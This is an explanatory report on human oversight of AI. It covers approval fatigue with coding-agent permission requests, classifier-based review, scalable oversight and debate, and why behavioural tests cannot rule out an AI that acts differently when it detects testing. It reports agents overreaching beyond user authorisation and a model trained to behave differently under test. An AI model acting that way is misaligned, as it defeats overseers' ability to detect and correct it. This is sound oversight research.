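### Is the last step too late?

Cohen and Pfaff both assume that people will stay involved in decisions. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that a person who only approves or vetoes a strike is involved too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore the person's influence but give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

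Ohlund's description of where the trials are heading gives some support to this worry. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he describes a human in the loop as someone who helps to create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. By the definitions in the opening section, a person whose consent the process needs is in the loop in both cases. But in the second case she has much less say over which options she sees, and a log of her approvals wouldn't show the difference.

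Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that shape every automated step. Slow-changing aims would stay fixed while the system adapted quickly to local conditions. They sketch this mathematically but report no trial, and their definitions are not yet consistent. For example, they use the symbol S(f) for the system's resulting behaviour in the text, but for the supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram.

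The Tornado case supports their diagnosis. The software had already classified the aircraft as a missile, and the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and little other information with which to question that classification. But the case also shows a danger in their remedy. People had chosen the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile in advance, engineers had built them into the software, and the British inquiry judged them too broad. Even with intent built into the software, testers would still have to find out whether the rules match what the commander wants in situations that nobody considered when writing them, and whether the operators can tell when they don't.

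## Do people catch harmful actions when an AI agent asks for approval?

Software developers who use coding agents (AI agents that write and run programs) may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. In a test with more than 1,000 people, participants caught only about one in seven dangerous commands planted among such requests. The company that ran the test makes the agent and used the result to justify asking people for approval less often.

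### What the reviewer sees

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Before some of these actions, the software pauses and asks for permission. A typical request in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can approve the command, approve it and all similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse.

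An approval request puts the developer in the loop, because the action waits for an answer. Most commands that only read files run without a request. If the developer approves all similar commands, the permission normally carries over to later sessions on the same project, so one hurried answer can remove many future checks.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the request what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that deletes old build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The command runs instructions stored in a file in each project, so the developer would have to open that file to see what will be deleted.

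Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The practitioners mostly understood an agent through what they could observe, such as its output and its changes to files, and were less sure what it did out of view. They considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. How closely they checked an action also depended on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent.

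### What an approval rate can't show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents before starting work, but only 3 per cent of individual requests.

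The contrast suggests that developers do read some of what the agent shows them. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, whereas most commands are routine and deserve approval. The rates also leave out actions that developers no longer review. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that people had become less careful, that the agent was proposing safer commands, or that the mix of people still using manual approval had changed.

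Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The table compares three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Requests rejected | Approval rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The 10 harmful ones | 99.9% | 10 |
| Inattentive | None | 100% | 0 |
| Fussy | 300 safe ones | 97% | 0 |

The approval rates of the perfect and inattentive reviewers differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The fussy reviewer often tells the agent to try something else because she dislikes its way of working, but she approves every harmful request. A manager who took a low approval rate as evidence of careful review would rank her highest.

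To tell these reviewers apart, an evaluator needs to plant errors or find out what the approved actions did. Checking a random sample of approvals takes a lot of work when harm is this rare. If the inattentive reviewer approved all 10,000 requests, a sample of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a harmful one. For a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator would have to check about 2,600.

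### One dangerous command per tester

To measure whether people catch planted errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

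The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent, and did equally well at any point in a session.

The design has two strengths. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the results measure how people respond to a first failure. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6 per cent figure by only about two percentage points either way.

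It is harder to say how well the figure describes developers at work. A developer protecting her own company's database has more reason to be careful than a tester in an artificial project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, both of which should have made detection easier. Anthropic does not report how often the testers objected to safe commands. Without that false-alarm rate, signal detection theory cannot be used to separate inattention from reluctance to object, and the poor result could reflect either or both.

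The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, people who click through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, with 943 commands stopped if either could have stopped a command. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Skitka's pairs of students likewise gained less from a second reviewer than they would have if their errors had been independent.

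### A company testing its own product

Anthropic published these results in the same announcement as its plan to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans a week later, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the test.

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real use by having an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures measure harm more directly than an approval rate does, but users had chosen the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety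 systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower without auto mode being any safer.

The classifier looked less effective in an earlier test, which Anthropic reported in March. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. Anthropic had collected these actions partly from sessions in which an employee refused permission, so a person had already caught some of them. Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August test therefore supports the claim that the classifier does better than a typical person clicking through requests, but not that it does better than an attentive one.

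### People can do better when they expect trouble

The nearest independent test found much better detection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants asked to approve each action individually stopped about 60 per cent of the overreach.

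These participants had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked. They read descriptions of everyday consequences instead of computer commands, and they had practised on examples beforehand. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had good reason to be suspicious. The day also ended after 18 actions, before they could get used to approving long runs of harmless requests. The study shows that people can refuse an agent's requests fairly often under favourable conditions, which is consistent with the much lower rate for a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

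Automated review also did less well in this study. A reviewing model let through about 46 per cent of the overreach, which is too close to the 40 per cent for individual approval to establish a difference. The study used different models and actions from Anthropic's test, so neither result shows how automated and human review compare in general.

Developers' own accounts fit the low detection rate better. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 21 per cent for letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 per cent for letting it connect to the internet or outside tools.

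Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a company that checks whether its developers review code carefully can't assume that they review commands carefully too. This matters because a command can leak a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

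Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported reviewing actions less carefully. Of this group, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

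### Approving less and interrupting more

A developer can supervise an agent by approving each action (staying "in the loop") or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong (staying "on the loop"). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users move toward the second approach as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

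Anthropic concluded that experienced users hadn't necessarily given up oversight, since the rise in interruptions suggests that they were watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interpreted the same figures more sceptically, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are possible, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91 per cent of turns still ran without interruption.

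Some of the increase in interruptions may only replace refusals. A new user who sees every request can stop an action by answering no, while an experienced user who has turned the requests off has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore object no more often than before. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push new users towards approving actions one at a time.

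Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. An evaluator can't tell from the number of interruptions or approvals how many harmful actions users missed.

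### How many agents can one person supervise?

A developer who doesn't have to approve every action can run several agents at once. Researchers who study human-robot interaction estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

machines per supervisor = unattended time / interaction time + 1

Unattended time is how long a machine can work acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review, the fan-out is 45/5 + 1, or 10, because the developer has time to review nine other agents while the first one works.

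Coding agents did sometimes work that long in early 2026. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, but the median was about 45 seconds. If an agent stopped after every 45 seconds of work and each stop needed 5 minutes of review, the fan-out would be 1.15, so one agent would take up nearly all of the developer's time.

The formula doesn't account for how many harmful actions a review catches, so shorter reviews raise fan-out even if they miss more. If the developer cuts each review from 5 minutes to 1, fan-out rises from 10 agents to 46. Suppose one run in 100 contains a harmful action, and 5-minute reviews catch 80 per cent of these while 1-minute reviews catch 20 per cent. In 100 hours, she would review 1,200 runs at 5 minutes each and miss about 2 harmful ones, or 6,000 runs at 1 minute each and miss 48. With the shorter reviews, she would supervise about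 five times as much work but miss 20 times as many harmful runs.

The calculation also assumes that no two agents need her at the same time and that she loses no time remembering what each was doing. A more important assumption is that an unattended agent can do no serious harm. If an agent deletes a database in the tenth minute, even a perfect review in the forty-fifth minute cannot prevent the loss.

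Permission requests could prevent such an action, but they use up the developer's attention. Suppose each agent asks for permission after a minute of work and she takes 15 seconds to answer. She can then supervise five agents at once (a fan-out of 5), but she has to make 240 decisions an hour. At that rate she would reach 50 requests in less than a quarter of an hour. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after that many requests.

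### Does approving actions erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent is trying to get her own work done while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that it will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Her skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued happens to plant operators.

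Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review even less careful. They present this loop as a risk and give no evidence that it has already made an agent harder to oversee. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

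They argue that people lose attention in the short term and skill in the long term. The drop in detection during Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention, subject to the reservation about fast clickers. A single session can't test the claim about skill, because researchers would have to follow developers over time. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closer to such a test, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

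One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Users of Claude Code change how they supervise it as they gain experience, although the available data don't show whether they get better at stopping harm.

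Anthropic argues instead that oversight should enable people to intervene when it matters. It advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but its critics partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, and they suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work before people review the related changes together. They add that organisations have to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and keep people practising without AI, because changes to the interface can't do all of this.

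Selective review would also make each decision matter more. In Anthropic's February study, its AI model classified 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface as irreversible. If the same share applied to the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, a developer who reviewed only irreversible actions would see 80. If these included all 10 harmful ones, one request in eight would deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would then approve 87.5 per cent and an inattentive one 100 per cent, so the approval rate would begin to help distinguish them. But if the filter classified a harmful action as reversible, nobody would review it before it ran.

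People don't necessarily look harder at requests when there are fewer of them. A third group in Yan's study set rules beforehand for whether the agent could take certain kinds of action always, never or only with permission. The average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach that went through rose from about 40 to 60 per cent, and in 133 of the 148 cases the participant had approved it. The groups differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of requests may not have been the cause. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often.

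Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which an organisation could do to test whether selective review works for its own staff. As in Anthropic's test, it could change only the text of a request, so that a wrong answer does no harm. It could then give reviewers who miss an error a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. They also warn that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing the agent any better. The planted errors would have to be rare and varied, or reviewers would learn to recognise them and still miss the agent's own mistakes.

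## Can explanations and AI reviewers help people judge work they cannot check?

Planted errors can show how much a reviewer misses. To make the work itself easier to judge, researchers have tried having the AI explain its answers, redesigning the reviewer's screen, or having a second AI criticise the first. These methods work best when the reviewer can check a specific claim herself, such as a quotation from a document. Researchers have hardly tested them on work for which nobody knows the right answer, where people would need them most.

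### When does an explanation help?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

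*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. An explanation therefore helps most when checking the answer takes much less work than producing it.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI whether a 60-page lease allows subletting. The AI says yes and quotes a clause. The tenant can check the clause in two minutes instead of spending an hour on the whole lease, and will probably notice if the AI has misread it. But if the AI has overlooked another clause that forbids subletting, the tenant can't discover that from the quotation.

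The head-scan tool has the same limitation. Marking regions makes its false alarms much easier to check than its missed bleeds. If the tool marks a region as a bleed, the radiologist can look there and decide whether she agrees, but if it clears the scan, it marks nothing, so she has to search the whole scan to check.

A fluent argument may persuade people of an answer they can't verify. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true or false answers. The models were equally persuasive either way with people who had little confidence in their own answers. They were less persuasive when they argued for a false answer to someone already confident of the true one. But people were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those were wrong, so only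 about 12 per cent of initial answers were both correct and held that confidently.

Giving people time to check may not be enough either. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from a language model and could research them online. Half also received guidance from the same model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

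### Redesigning the reviewer's screen

A reviewer may also need help deciding where to look. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they suggested concentrating on answers with full or zero points, unusual answers, and cases where a small error could make a student fail. When they then made paper mock-ups of a better interface, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, since the task was to oversee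 the grading rather than repeat it.

Several participants wanted the interface to show how confident the AI was in each grade, so that they could start with the least certain ones. How well this works depends on how many of the errors are among those grades. Suppose the AI has graded 8 of the 82 answers wrongly and a reviewer has time to read 20. If the 20 least certain grades include 6 of the errors, she can find those 6. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they will include only about 2 on average. To find out which is true, the organisation would also have to check a random sample of the confident grades.

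Some groups also wanted the AI to have a friendly character, and one proposed a penguin that would dance when a good answer appeared. The researchers warned that a humanlike AI might be easier to connect with but could increase bias.

In the three-month tutor study described in the opening section, Faas and colleagues tried similar ideas in a working interface. In the ninth week, they gave the eight tutors a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones, a way to save conversations for later, an inbox with comments on their feedback, and a way to message students. They also changed the AI assistant's instructions based on the tutors' earlier feedback, mainly to make it explain less and give away less in its hints.

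The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But only one rated the work as more connected to other people than before, and the others rated it the same or less connected, even though the tutors said in discussion that sharing had created a sense of community. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group.

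The new interface also couldn't resolve disagreements about what the assistant should do. One tutor criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, and Faas and colleagues concluded that the teaching team or another responsible body had to set one. An interface can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure how many the tutors catch.

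Neither study measured whether reviewers caught more mistakes. Interested reviewers may well stay attentive for longer, but the satisfaction ratings can't confirm it.

### Testing non-experts against experts

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the broader problem of supervising AI systems in ways that still work when the systems know or can do more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to study this problem with existing AI, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The method is called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts.

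For example, a group without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model. They may question the model however they like but may not consult doctors or medical literature. When they are satisfied with the result, doctors assess it. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method reliable enough that the non-experts no longer need the doctors' assessment.

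Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version, in which people answered questions while chatting with an AI assistant and the researchers scored the answers against an existing key. One task used specialist exam questions. The other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read them. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

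The results came from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because that person did too well without help to count as a non-expert compared with the AI.

People can get such gains without being able to judge the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows 30 per cent of the answers to a four-option exam and guesses the rest, and so scores 47.5 per cent. An AI is right 65 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, she scores 30 + 0.65 × 70, or 75.5 per cent. She beats the AI by 10.5 points without checking any of its answers. If the AI improves to 95 per cent, the same strategy beats it by only 1.5 points.

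Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the conversations made answers worse. But the result casts doubt on the idea that careful questioning produced the gains.

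Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that most people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and had advice on how to question it. Participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the AI, which scored 75 per cent when asked directly.

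Each participant answered four questions, and the AI's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of them, which gave 192 wrong answers in all. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of these cases, but in 20 of the 72 the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation. According to the researchers' analysis, participants reached the right answer by questioning the AI and weighing its replies, or at least caught it contradicting itself, in only 40 of the 192 cases (21 per cent).

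Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and did better when it was wrong. They answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the improvement was not significant. The probabilities they gave for their answers were further from the truth on average. The AI was usually right, so by deferring to it less, they lost some of the benefit of its advice.

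### Letting two AIs argue

In "debate", which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that a false argument will be easier to expose than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the standard version of consultancy, the AI has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

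*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on questions about science-fiction stories. The AIs could read the story, but the judges could not. A tool checked whether the quotations in each argument came from the text. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct one of two answers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
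|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People gained 28 points from debate, but we can learn little about an ordinary AI assistant from the comparison with consultancy. A consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge has no reason to defer to it, whereas an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer and may be right far more often. An AI judge that could read the stories answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so people would probably have done better by accepting its answers than by judging debates. Debate is more useful if the AI might be trying to mislead people, because then accepting its answers could be disastrous.

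The judges could also rely on confirmed quotations. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to mathematics, programming and other tasks, with AI judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of debate's advantage in the story experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence the judge lacked.

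*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people across several experiments. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share who chose the right answer rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate. Consultancy produced no improvement, with 51 per cent correct before and 49 per cent after.

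The 16-point gain is a smaller success than it seems, because guessing between the two possible answers would have raised the group from 41 per cent to about 50 per cent. When the researchers also included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61 per cent of the judgements after the debate were right. Among people who were at least 75 per cent confident, 74 per cent were right. An organisation could use confidence to decide which cases need another look, but about a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

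Combining people's judgements helped more than group discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, giving more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Group discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

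A simpler method is to have one AI propose an answer and another criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with weaker AI models as judges, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judges became clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. A single criticism brought nearly all the benefit, and further argument made no measurable difference.

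In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its comments seemed to replace the judge's own checks. Without a critic, one judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent. People may also check less when they have an AI reviewer, so an organisation that adds one should measure whether people still check the work themselves.

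### Does the help last as AI improves?

A more capable AI may produce better criticism but also make mistakes that are harder to find. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found both effects, and Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight tasks as the capability gap between overseer and system varied. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success rates fell on all four tasks as the overseen system became stronger.

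Khan and colleagues found more encouraging results. When they selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the debaters improved more at arguing for the truth than for falsehoods, and judges became more accurate. With a single consultant, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. These results support having an opponent, but the study used older models and questions where an opponent could answer a falsehood with a quotation.

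*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes an experiment in which arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped people. This may be because the models were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink further as they improve. The models argued without an opponent, so the result doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues, but it does suggest that a person shouldn't rely on false arguments sounding weaker.

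Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a wide gap in ability between judge and critic isn't always a problem. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while the critic could solve 62.5 per cent. The judge could still test the critic's objection against the puzzle. If the objection had been as hard to check as the original answer, a better critic might have made little difference.

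### Questions without known answers

All of these accuracy figures depend on an answer key. The story questions had agreed answers, the programs could be tested, and each puzzle had one correct solution. Scalable oversight is meant for work that has no answer key. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate tasks that require scalable oversight. If an AI trained with one of these methods seems to misbehave, the overseer may be unable to tell whether the AI is wrong or she has misunderstood.

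Mathematical guarantees don't remove this difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking an AI's claims over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check wrongly. Suppose, for example, that a check done properly lets through 30 per cent of false claims, and that the person does 10 per cent of checks wrongly and accepts the claim each time. A false claim then has a 37 per cent chance of passing one check and about a 5 per cent chance of passing three independent checks.

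But if the person's mistakes come from misunderstanding 10 per cent of the claims, she will repeat them in every round. A false claim then has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving three checks, and no number of checks can reduce that chance below 10 per cent. To choose between these calculations, an evaluator needs to measure the person's errors on claims already known to be false, and then assume that the same error rates apply to claims nobody has been able to settle.

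Bowman and colleagues reply that the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment don't know the answers while they work. They are in a similar position to experts supervising a future AI that knows more than they do, except that the researchers can find the mistakes afterwards. If a method works on the first attempt across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, that is evidence it will also work on questions beyond the experts' knowledge. If researchers waited for questions that no expert can answer, they would be unable to learn from failures.

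This is a good argument for doing the experiments, because a method that fails when experts can score it is unlikely to work when they can't. It is harder to infer from good results that a method will work on unanswered questions, because that assumes they differ from the test questions mainly in difficulty. The unanswered questions may also offer less to check. A debater can quote a story to support an answer about it, but no quotation can settle whether a proposed research programme will succeed. For some work, such as the tutors' reviews, people may not even agree on what a right answer would be.

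Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could divide such judgements into smaller claims that people can check, such as a hidden assumption in a research proposal. They say their experiments don't test this. A person might also check every small claim correctly and still miss a problem the critic never mentioned.

Researchers could get closer to real conditions by using questions that nobody can answer yet but that later events will settle. For example, judges could hear AIs argue over which of two planned experiments will work, record their verdicts, and be scored when the results arrive. This would keep researchers from choosing only questions that experts can already answer. But it would take longer than a test with known answers, and it would leave out questions that events never settle, such as whether a rejected plan would have worked better.

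## What can the interface not reveal about an AI system?

Even a reviewer who judged every answer correctly would learn only how the system behaves in the situations she saw. Another system could behave the same way in all of them and differently elsewhere. To predict what a system will do in new situations, a reviewer therefore has to make assumptions about how it works and where people will use it.

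### Two tools with the same test results

Suppose a hospital compares two head-scan tools on 1,000 scans from its only scanner. Tool A looks for bleeds in every scan. Tool B does the same, except that it marks nothing on scans from a newer model of scanner. In the test, both tools miss the same 10 of 50 bleeds and draft the same reports. Radiologists would have no reason to respond faster to one tool, override it more often or trust it less. If the hospital then buys the newer scanner, Tool B will miss every bleed on its scans.

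Testing more scans from the old scanner wouldn't help. A larger test would give a more precise miss rate, but the two tools have the same miss rate on those scans. Bayes' rule shows how much the evaluator should learn from the test:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of these results with A / chance of these results with B)

The two chances are equal, so the fraction is 1. If the evaluator initially thought she was nine times as likely to have Tool A as Tool B, she should still think so after a million scans.

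Statisticians say that such data do not identify which tool produced them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers intend. Its theorem assumes that evaluators can test only a finite number of situations, that a system may respond to signs of being tested, and that two possible systems behave the same in every tested situation but differently in others. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour in the tested situations can tell the two systems apart.

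The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such systems exist, so the theorem doesn't show how likely an evaluator is to meet the dangerous one. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility. He also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a system deliberately, but not how often one arises by accident.

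Tests can still reveal faults, but a good result is harder to interpret. If Tool B had cleared an obvious bleed during the trial, the hospital would have known something was wrong with it.

### Assumptions that make a good result informative

One helpful assumption is that the test cases come from real use. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, three simulated agents have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, another relies on the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. All three can pass every test. If the evaluator instead drew ten layouts from real use, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one had no guardrails. Sampling rarer conditions would take far more layouts, for the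 same reason that detecting rare failures takes many trials.

The evaluator also has to assume that the system's behaviour is stable, meaning that the developer doesn't change it after the test and the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Knowing how the system works can support this assumption or partly replace it. If engineers know that a tool never receives information about the scanner, directly or through the image, they can rule out Tool B without testing the tool on a new scanner.

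Older machines usually met these conditions better. An infusion pump has a limited set of inputs, and its engineers can trace how a button press controls the motor. Aircraft engineers had equations for how an aircraft responded to the control stick.

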